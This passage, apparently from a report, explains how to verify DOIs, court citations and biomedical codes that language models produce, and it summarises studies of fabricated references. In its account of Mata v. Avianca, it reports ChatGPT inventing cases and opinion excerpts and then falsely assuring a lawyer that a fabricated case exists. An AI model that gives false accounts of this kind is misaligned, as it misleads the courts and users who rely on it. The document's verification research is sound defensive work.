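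A program that compares the year in a DOI with the publication year should also accept at least the year before. The code S0895-7177(00)00291 has 00 in brackets for the year, but it belongs to an article by Egghe and Rousseau published in 2001. Similarly, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article whose DOI, 10.1038/s41586-025-10072-4, gives the year as 025.

### ISBNs and dates in other DOIs

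Many book DOIs contain an ISBN. The second edition of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a Springer textbook, has the DOI 10.1007/978-0-387-84858-7, and its chapter DOIs add an underscore and a number. The ISBN passes the thirteen-digit test, but it belongs to the e-book and may differ from the one on a printed copy. A model that can reproduce the book's DOI can also write one for any chapter, real or not, and the ISBN in it will pass.

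The DOI Foundation's documentation gives an example DOI built from the ISBN 978-86-123-4567-8, a placeholder that fails the check-digit test because its last digit should be 2.

Preprints on the server arXiv have numbers that contain the year and month of submission. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* cites one with the DOI 10.48550/arXiv.2309.05217, so it was submitted in September 2023. The remaining digits number that month's papers in order. A journal may publish a preprint a year or more later, so 2309 is compatible with a reference dated 2024, but not with one dated 2021. A match is weak evidence of recall because a model can easily make the number agree with the year it gives, but a number later than the claimed date is much stronger evidence of an error.

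These tests apply only to DOIs that fit a known pattern, so any other DOI remains untested and may still be valid. DataCite, an agency that registers DOIs, advises against putting readable information in suffixes because the meaning of that information may change, and it offers automatically generated ones such as 33bv-s284. Wass (2024), who worked for ten years at Crossref, another such agency, warns developers against generalising from the patterns they see.

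### Why a working DOI can still be wrong

In February 2023, Gunther Eysenbach, the founder of JMIR Publications, asked ChatGPT for a highly cited article from one of his journals, *JMIR Medical Education*. ChatGPT named a 2019 review of mobile apps, with six authors and the DOI 10.2196/12998, as he reports in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence* (Eysenbach, 2023). When he objected that the DOI was wrong, ChatGPT apologised and gave 10.2196/13020. The review does not exist, and both DOIs lead to real articles in JMIR journals on other topics.

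ChatGPT gave the right prefix and a number around 13000, which is plausible for 2019 because JMIR's suffixes seem to rise over time (Eysenbach's article from March 2023 is 46885, and another from April 2024 is 52935). A program that tested only whether the DOIs resolved would have accepted both, but comparing the title in the registry with the title ChatGPT gave would have exposed them.

A guessed DOI is more likely to resolve when the publisher has used more of the numbers in its range. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of how often guesses would resolve for a model that knows the pattern.

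| Example | What a program can check offline | Does a guess resolve? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3 | ISSN, year, last character | Rarely |
| 10.1016/j.jcms.2025.08.004 | Journal, year, month | Often |
| 10.1007/978-0-387-84858-7_2 | ISBN | Often, if the ISBN is right |
| 10.48550/arXiv.2309.05217 | Year, month | Often |
| 10.2196/52935 | Rough date | Often |
| 10.15138/33bv-s284 | Nothing | Almost never |

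If a journal with Lancet-style codes publishes 2,000 items a year, it uses 2% of the 100,000 possible article numbers. Only one of the eleven possible last characters is right for each number, so a random guess resolves about 1 time in 550. On arXiv, recent months have had more than 20,000 papers each. A guess that combines one of those months with a low number will nearly always lead to a real paper, but it will lead to the right one less than 1 time in 20,000.

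A tester can therefore measure recall of DOIs by counting the correct matches, even without a check digit. Lucky matches are rare enough to ignore in most cases. An exception is the second pattern in the table, where getting the month right may leave only 20 or 30 possible articles.

### The first measurements, from 2023

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. The reviews contained 636 references, and 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that do not exist. Only 2% of the invented articles were listed under an invented journal, so a model could often have given an invented article its journal's real DOI prefix and ISSN.

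A link did not indicate that a reference was real. GPT-3.5 included links in 18% of its invented references but only 5% of its real ones. When a reference to a real work had a link, the link led to that work 60% of the time for GPT-3.5 (only about 5 links) and 70% of the time for GPT-4 (only about 27).

The topic or prompt apparently had a large effect on how many references were invented. Sharun, Banu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research*, found that GPT-3.5 had invented 15% of 86 journal references, compared with 73% of the journal articles in Walters and Wilder's sample.

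Neither study tested DOIs systematically, but Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*. In the summer of 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 to write introductions on ten topics and give a DOI for each reference.

| | Natural sciences | Humanities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References | 55 | 47 |
| The work exists | 40 (72.7%) | 36 (76.6%) |
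| The DOI exists | 39 (70.9%) | 18 (38.3%) |
| The DOI is the right one | 18 (32.7%) | 4 (8.5%) |

The model named real works about equally often in both fields, so the difference is mainly in the DOIs. Some of that difference probably doesn't reflect poorer recall, because many books and older humanities articles have no DOI. The last two rows show that a DOI can resolve and still be wrong for the reference. This was true of 21 of the 39 existing DOIs in the natural sciences and 14 of the 18 in the humanities.

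Mugaanyi and colleagues also measured how far each DOI was from the correct one, but their reported results are inconsistent. They describe the measure as edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. The averages are 64.13 for the natural sciences and 42.15 for the humanities, yet the abstract reports a greater distance in the humanities. An edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer string, and most DOIs have fewer than 30 characters, so an average of 64 is implausible. The figures are probably similarity scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which the software they used can report. If so, the natural-science DOIs were closer to the correct ones, as the abstract implies.

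### Naser's audit of ten models

Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* covers newer models and far more references. Ten models, mostly the smaller ones in their families, produced 69,557 references on 101 topics without using search. A program looked for each reference in three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, weighting the title at 60% and the authors and year at 20% each. The prompts did not ask for DOIs, so the audit measures how well models recall papers, not identifiers.

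The program counted a reference as invented if it scored below 80. By that standard, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, whose papers are probably scarcer in training data.

Those rates are almost certainly too high. More than half of the references counted as invented scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search classified 71 of a sample of 75 from that range as real, along with 8 of 75 with lower scores. Applying these shares to all 69,557 references suggests that about 17% were invented, compared with the audit's overall rate of 42%. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the rates for individual models fell to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Kimi K2.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the model with the highest rate.

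Models invented more references when asked for recent papers than when asked for classic ones. The rate was 74.1% when the prompt asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, and 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole sample. The total may also include a third type of prompt, in which the models chose papers from a list they were given, and nearly all of those references should be real.

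The statistics for this comparison do not resolve the problem. The reported chi-squared of 917.6 and effect size of 0.115 together imply about 69,400 references, nearly the whole sample, but a gap of 19 points between two groups of similar size should give an effect size of about 0.20. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size, since all ten models did worse on recent papers. A gap in this direction also makes sense, because recent papers have had less time to appear in training data.

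None of the 3,030 answers in the audit's control condition contained a formal citation, but the control prompts told the models not to cite anything. The result is therefore weak evidence for the audit's conclusion that models invent references only when asked for them.

### Spotting invented references without a database

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, reduced to 27 features such as title length, number of authors and year. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random invented reference as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.876, where 0.5 is chance. On models left out of its training, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

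The most useful clues were in the author lists. Invented references listed fewer authors, and 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. This may be partly an artefact, because authors count towards the match score. A real paper with an incomplete author list is more likely to score below 80, so the classifier learns to label it as invented. The classifier could still help to decide which references to look up first, but it is much weaker than a lookup.

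Agreement between models worked better. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. A later passage gives 91.8% for three models, which probably means exactly three, since the share for five or more was 97%. Asking one model three times also helped. Titles it gave more than once were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once.

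Both filters favour famous papers. If only one model recalls an obscure paper, the filter that requires models to agree discards it along with the invented ones. Agreement on a title also doesn't show that any of the models would give the right DOI.

### Newer models without search

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages. They asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply the missing reference with a DOI or its entry number in PubMed, a database of medical literature. They counted a reference as verifiable if its title was real and at least one identifier led to that paper.

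Across all models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not exist, 30.9% were verifiable, and 12.0% gave a real title without a correct identifier. The models therefore failed to give a correct identifier for 28% of the real papers they named. In one case, a model gave the exact title of a study on heart disease and fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

The best models usually got the identifier right, but not always the authors.

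| Model | Verifiable | Authors right, if verifiable | Every field right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

When Sonnet 4.5 got the author list wrong, it had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. It had therefore retained many links between papers and their DOIs without retaining the full author lists. A correct DOI is good evidence that the model recalled the paper, but the rest of the reference still needs checking.

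The five models first released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their references. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, because 50 of the 69 passages had originally contained an invented reference, and some of those may have no suitable paper to find. The results do not cover models released since May 2026.

### Models with search

Web search helps models supply DOIs but does not eliminate errors. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models used web search for 97.4% of the entries. They gave the correct DOI 75.5% of the time, omitted it 16.0% of the time and gave a wrong one about 8.5% of the time.

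| Papers | Correct DOIs |
| --- | --- |
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 90.0% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 73.0% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 52.2% |

Rao and Callison-Burch think a similar decline across all fields of the entries shows that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The data support this only in part, because famous papers are also easier to find online. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% on AI papers from 2025 to 34.6% on those from 2026, although its training data ended before either group was published. Memory cannot explain that drop, which the researchers attribute to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet. The 49 entries that GPT-5 wrote without searching are better evidence for memory. All but one were for highly cited papers, and 85.1% of the fields in these entries were correct.

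A second step, in which the models revised their entries using records from a bibliographic database, raised the share of completely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. This step rarely did harm, with a regression rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and consulted the database in a single step.

Like DOIs, web addresses have no check digit and are easy for a model to imitate. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses cited by ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them with search. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those addresses had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed. DOIs avoid most of this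 ambiguity because a publisher can move an article without breaking its DOI. A DOI that is not in the registry was most likely mistyped or invented.

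## Legal citations: volume, page, court and year that must agree

An American legal citation has several parts that must agree. For example, lawyers cite a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington as *J.D. v. Azar*, 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019). These citations have no check digit, and no free registry covers every court decision the way the DOI registry covers DOIs.

| Part | Example | Meaning |
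| --- | --- | --- |
| Case name | *J.D. v. Azar* | the parties |
| Volume | 925 | one book in the series |
| Reporter | F.3d | the series, here the *Federal Reporter*, third series |
| Page | 1291 | where the decision begins |
| Court | D.C. Cir. | the appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| Year | 2019 | when the court decided the case |

Lawyers often add a second page number, called a pincite, to show where in the decision the relevant passage is.

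### Rules a program can test

The reporter in a legal citation has to exist. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the manual for a free lookup service, gives the example "33 Umbrella 422", which looks like a citation, but "Umbrella" is not a known reporter.

The reporter must also match the court. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues explain in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) that the *U.S. Reports* contain all the Supreme Court's decisions and no others. Federal appeals court decisions appear in the *Federal Reporter*, and federal trial court decisions appear in the *Federal Supplement*. A citation that places a trial court's decision in F.3d, the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, is therefore wrong.

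The volume has to fit the year. Volume 212 of F.3d contains decisions from 2000, volume 516 from 2008, volume 772 from 2014 and volume 925 from 2019, so the series grew by roughly 30 to 45 volumes a year. A mismatch can reveal a typing error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe a brief written before language models were widespread that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001). The correct volume is 276, and volume 216 dates from 2000, not 2001. A wrong last digit would shift the date by only a few months, so it would often go unnoticed.

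Finally, the page must be the first page of a decision in that volume. The other rules can be checked with small tables, but this one requires a list of where every decision begins, which amounts to a registry.

### Neutral citations

Courts in many countries number their own decisions, so citations do not depend on a publisher's books. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who had cited an invented case, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. The High Court's judgment on the matter is [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). EWHC is the High Court of England and Wales, Admin is its Administrative Court, and 2778 is a running number for the year.

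A program can test whether the court exists, whether the bracketed division belongs to it and whether the number is too high for the date. It can't test much else, and a guessed number will often match a real but unrelated judgment, as with DOIs numbered in sequence.

The European Case Law Identifier has a similar structure. In ECLI:EU:C:2014:317, the parts after the label are the jurisdiction (the European Union), the court (the Court of Justice), the year and a number. Some courts include more detail in the last part. For example, the identifier for a ruling on bond purchases by Germany's constitutional court, ECLI:DE:BVerfG:2020:rs20200505.2bvr085915, ends with the full date, 5 May 2020, and the case number, 2 BvR 859/15. A program can check that date against the year and the rest of the reference.

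### Nine false citations in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and in March 2023 his firm filed the results in court. Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the cases. When the judge demanded copies, Mata's lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

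The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The reporter covers the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Volume 925 fits the year 2019 and has a page 1339, but no decision begins on that page. Judge Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that the page belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins 48 pages earlier and comes from a different court. The docket number on the invented opinion, 18-13694, also belongs to another case. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

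One of the lawyers later gave the year of *Varghese* as 2009 in a declaration to the court. A program would have flagged that citation without looking up the case, because volume 925 contains decisions from about ten years later.

*Varghese* itself cited further cases. Castel traced nine false citations in all to what actually stands on the page.

| False citation | Decision on that page | Begins there? | Same court? |
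| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* | No | No |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* | No | No |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* | Yes | Yes |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | Yes | Yes |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* | No | No |
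| *Hyatt*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | two brief orders | Yes | Yes |
| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* | No | Yes |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* | No | Yes |
| *BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th* | No | No |

All nine citations pass every test that needs no lookup. In each, the reporter covers the court and the volume fits the year. ChatGPT had evidently learned how these parts go together, so passing these tests is almost no evidence of recall. Six of the nine fail when someone looks up the first page, and the other three fail only when someone compares the case name.

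If decisions in these books average about ten pages, about one page in ten is a first page, so random guesses would produce about one hit among the nine citations. There were three, so the model may have retained some real page numbers without the cases they belong to, but nine citations are too few to tell.

Two of the errors look like partial recall. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court case, at 516 U.S. 217, and *In re BDC 56 LLC* is a real case, at 330 F.3d 111. Both false citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter and page.

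### A Westlaw number from 2025

Many American decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a number from a commercial database such as Westlaw. These numbers have even less structure than page references. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 2025 case in Pennsylvania. A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as 2019 WL 1396975, a decision of a Pennsylvania appeals court from 27 March 2019. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided on 28 March 2019.

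The identifier contains a year and a serial number but no court, so a program can test only whether the number fits the date. This number is off by one day. The model had either retained a real number and its approximate date or learned how the numbers rise during a year.

A mismatch between a Westlaw number and the decision's date does not always mean the citation is wrong. Among the 2025 decisions that Liu and colleagues cite, 2025 WL 2676569 is from 18 September, while the higher 2025 WL 3049873 is from 12 September. Westlaw presumably assigns the number when it adds a decision, which may be weeks after the court issued it, so a number that is too low for its date is more suspicious than one that is too high.

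Only a Westlaw subscriber can easily see which case a Westlaw number belongs to. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that someone who finds a false printed citation in an opponent's filing has reason to distrust the Westlaw citations too, but without access can't tell which are false.

### Error rates, from 2023 models to GPT-5.1

Dahl and colleagues gave four models only the name of a case and asked for its citation. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the prompt included three worked examples.

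| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | Trial courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 | 95.3% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the models did worse on lower courts, which is also the overall pattern across the study's questions. GPT-4 did better on lower courts, possibly because it declined more often to answer about obscure cases. The study counted refusals as non-errors, but describes them as generally rare.

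GPT-4 was also asked to name the court that decided a case, given the case's name and citation. It was right every time for Supreme Court cases, where the format alone gives the answer because the *U.S. Reports* cover no other court. It was wrong 49% of the time for the courts of appeals, where there are 13 to choose from, and 83% of the time for the 94 trial courts.

Models also generally made fewer errors on well-known cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply for roughly the top tenth of cases. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases.

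Asking a model whether a case exists was not a useful check. GPT-3.5 almost always answered yes for real cases, but the models tended to answer yes for any case. When given examples, Llama 2 denied the existence of all 15,000 cases. In *Mata*, ChatGPT told the lawyer that *Varghese*, a fabricated case, "does indeed exist".

More recently, Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter reference. The false citation rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

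The rise since GPT-4o doesn't necessarily mean recall got worse, because the models chose which cases to cite. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark decisions that other courts had cited more than 500 times, while later models cited less familiar ones. A model that cites less familiar cases can have a higher error rate even if it knows more of them. Either way, a judge has to deal with more citations per document and with cases that are harder to check.

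*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) reports a far higher figure. When models had to recall authorities without looking anything up, 20 of 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. This measure includes answers that overlap too little with the expected authorities, so it is not the share of cases that were invented. The task is also much harder, since the model can't choose a case it already knows.

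Legal research tools search a database before they answer, but a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found error rates of 17% to 33%. Those errors include real sources that do not support the answer, so the rates are not comparable with those for invented citations.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, collects court decisions about material invented by AI. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

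Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on invented content, and discussed the use of AI in more than passing. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. Because the database covers only what courts noticed and wrote about, it does not measure how often filings contain false citations.

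The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. However, the database had 1,455 entries on 17 May and grew by 879 in the next six months, though there were only about 700 new cases in that time, judging by the quarterly figures. He probably added some older decisions late, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

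A barrister's separate count of UK cases reached 100 in October 2026, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

A false citation does not prove that anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI for that section, and the court did not establish where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI incidents listed *State v. Smith* anyway. Liu and colleagues found a court discussing a made-up citation in 2009, so the problem predates chatbots, though it was rare then.

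### Parsing and looking up citations

The most useful open tool for finding citations in a text is eyecite, which the non-profit Free Law Project built with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. It identifies the volume, reporter and page, and corrects variants such as "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". Its developers analysed more than 50 million citations and believe it recognises every reporter abbreviation in American case law.

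Free Law Project's lookup service uses eyecite and compares the results with CourtListener, its database of court opinions. The service had nearly ten million citations when Free Law Project (2024) launched it, and now has 18,119,492. For each citation, it reports one of these results:

| Result | Example or cause |
| --- | --- |
| Found | 576 U.S. 644, *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Not found | 1 U.S. 200 |
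| Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| Several matches | 1 H. 150, where H. can mean reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York |
| Not looked up | more than 250 citations in one request |

Several short decisions can also share a page, as they do on the page given in the false *Hyatt* citation. A "found" result means only that some decision has that citation, so a program still has to compare the case names.

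Case names can also cause false alarms. LawNext (2025) tested CiteCheck AI, which uses CourtListener, on a brief with some made-up citations added. The tool caught the made-up citations but also rejected some real cases because the brief had abbreviated their names. It gave real cases cited only by a Westlaw number the same warning as the made-up ones.

Liu and colleagues measured how AI models respond to such gaps. Their test set had 129 correct citations for which CourtListener returned no match. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% and more often searched elsewhere or left the question open.

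In the full test, the researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and let the models search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found all the non-existent citations and 97.1% of the mismatched names, but only 18.2% of the wrong pincites, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Across all error types, only 47.6% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, so in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false.

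Case citations are easier to check in Canada than in the United States. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers all Canadian jurisdictions and is generally complete for decisions since 2001, so a person can usually confirm that a case exists with one search. However, CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so open checking programs cannot use it.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

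Some of the citations in the invented *Varghese* opinion were correct. One was *In re Rimstat, Ltd.*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000), a real decision about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. But *Varghese* cited it in a discussion of how bankruptcy pauses lawsuits. Every part of the citation agrees and a lookup finds the right case, so someone has to read the decision to discover the error.

GPT-5 caught 84.0% of such misrepresentations in Liu and colleagues' test. Many of these were true statements that the researchers had altered, and errors in real filings may be harder to spot. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces another test in which a model judges a claim against a source it is given, this one using recent appeals decisions.

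Correcting a citation's form can leave the false claim in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. After the other side complained about invented quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

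Even a correctly described decision may no longer be good law, because a later court may have overturned it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case. Established citators require a subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks also describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that a client did not need to give up.

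### What courts require of lawyers

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is older than language models, makes anyone who files a document certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule also covers people without a lawyer. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He fined Mata's two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He also made them write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion generated by ChatGPT.

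Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A lookup can establish that a case exists and has the right name, volume and page, but it can't confirm a quotation or a pincite. Some other jurisdictions require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, an Ohio federal court warned in 2024 that it would disregard citations without a pincite. A pincite makes a claim quicker to check because the reader knows which page to open.

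In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court held that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, so it did not need to know whether AI had produced the two fictitious cases in the brief. It struck those citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

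## Gene Ontology and ICD-10 codes: how recall follows frequency

The Gene Ontology is a structured vocabulary for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. Each of its roughly 43,000 terms has a seven-digit code without a check digit. Unlike court decisions, the terms are all on one free list, so a researcher can ask a model for every code and look up every answer. This measures recall directly instead of estimating it from a pass rate.

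Nobody can work out a Gene Ontology code from its term. For example, kidney development is GO:0001822 and kidney morphogenesis is GO:0060993. A model that gives the correct code has therefore nearly always recalled it. However, the codes for nucleus (0005634), mitochondrion (0005739) and cytosol (0005829) share their first four digits, so a model can learn how a group of codes begins without learning any full code.

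The first characters of a code in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, indicate its category. Codes that start with R are for signs and symptoms, such as R26.2 for difficulty walking, and codes that start with M54 are for back pain. A model that has learned the category has at most ten values to choose from for the next digit, so a partly right code is weak evidence of recall. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that most near misses differ from the right code only at the last one or two levels of the hierarchy, which is consistent with a model having learned the category and guessing the rest.

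### Asking for every code

The largest test of this kind dates from the time of GPT-4. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four models the label of each concept and asked for only its code. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. The concepts came from the Gene Ontology, ICD-10, Uberon (a vocabulary of animal anatomy) and Wikidata (a general knowledge base). To save money, they used only the shorter ICD-10 codes and a sample of Wikidata.

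| List | Labels | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes for other terms. Only 7.6% of its errors on the Gene Ontology were invented codes, compared with 30.2% on ICD-10. Of all its Gene Ontology answers, about 81% were real but wrong codes and 7% were invented. On ICD-10, about 44% were real but wrong and 19% were invented. If Gene Ontology codes had a check digit, and GPT-4 had learned it along with each code, at least 93% of its answers would have passed the check, although only 13% were right.

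GPT-4 invented 9.6% of the distinct Gene Ontology codes it wrote and 20.1% of the distinct ICD-10 codes. The highest share was 62%, for Pythia on ICD-10. A possible reason for the higher shares on ICD-10 is that a model can combine a real category with a final digit that the category doesn't use.

The models also gave the same code for many different labels. Pythia wrote only 30 different codes for the 15,543 Uberon labels, and GPT-4 wrote 12,308 for the 42,854 Gene Ontology labels. Since each code belongs to one term, at most 12,308 of GPT-4's answers could have been right, so we can tell without looking up any codes that its accuracy was below 29%. The weaker models mostly repeated the codes of popular concepts, but GPT-4 showed no such preference.

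### Codes that appear more often on the web

For each Gene Ontology and ICD-10 code, Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web pages that contain both the code and its label. They sorted the codes into 50 bands from rarest to most common. GPT-4's accuracy rose almost steadily from band to band, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. In some of the bands with the most common codes, it got every Gene Ontology code right and more than 80% of the ICD-10 codes.

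Those correlations are high partly because they compare averages, which hide differences between individual codes. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) looked at individual codes and found correlations of only 0.31 to 0.33 between how often a code appears and whether GPT-4 got it right. Their measure probably understates the link because a few codes have extremely high counts.

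They counted mentions in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and tested four kinds of identifier. One kind came from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a list of signs of disease.

| What GPT-4 had to give | Average mentions of the name | Average mentions of the identifier | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPO code | 22,255 | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology code | 72,887 | 17 | 33% |
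| UniProt accession number | 19,016 | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% |

Accuracy rises with how often the identifier itself appears in text, and hardly depends on how often the name does. Thousands of articles mention ataxia, but few print HP:0001251 beside it, so a model can describe ataxia in detail and still fail to recall its code. Gene symbols differ because they abbreviate the gene's name (TP53 is tumor protein p53), so a model can partly derive them from the name.

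Frequency still only partly predicts recall. A statistical model based on the number of mentions picked out 462 HPO terms whose codes GPT-4 was likely to get right, and GPT-4 got 57% of them right. It also got 7% of the other 18,338 right, or nearly 1,300 codes, about five times as many as in the first group. GPT-4's training data must have included many of those codes from sources outside PubMed Central, perhaps databases or the HPO's own files.

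### Which codes a model gets right

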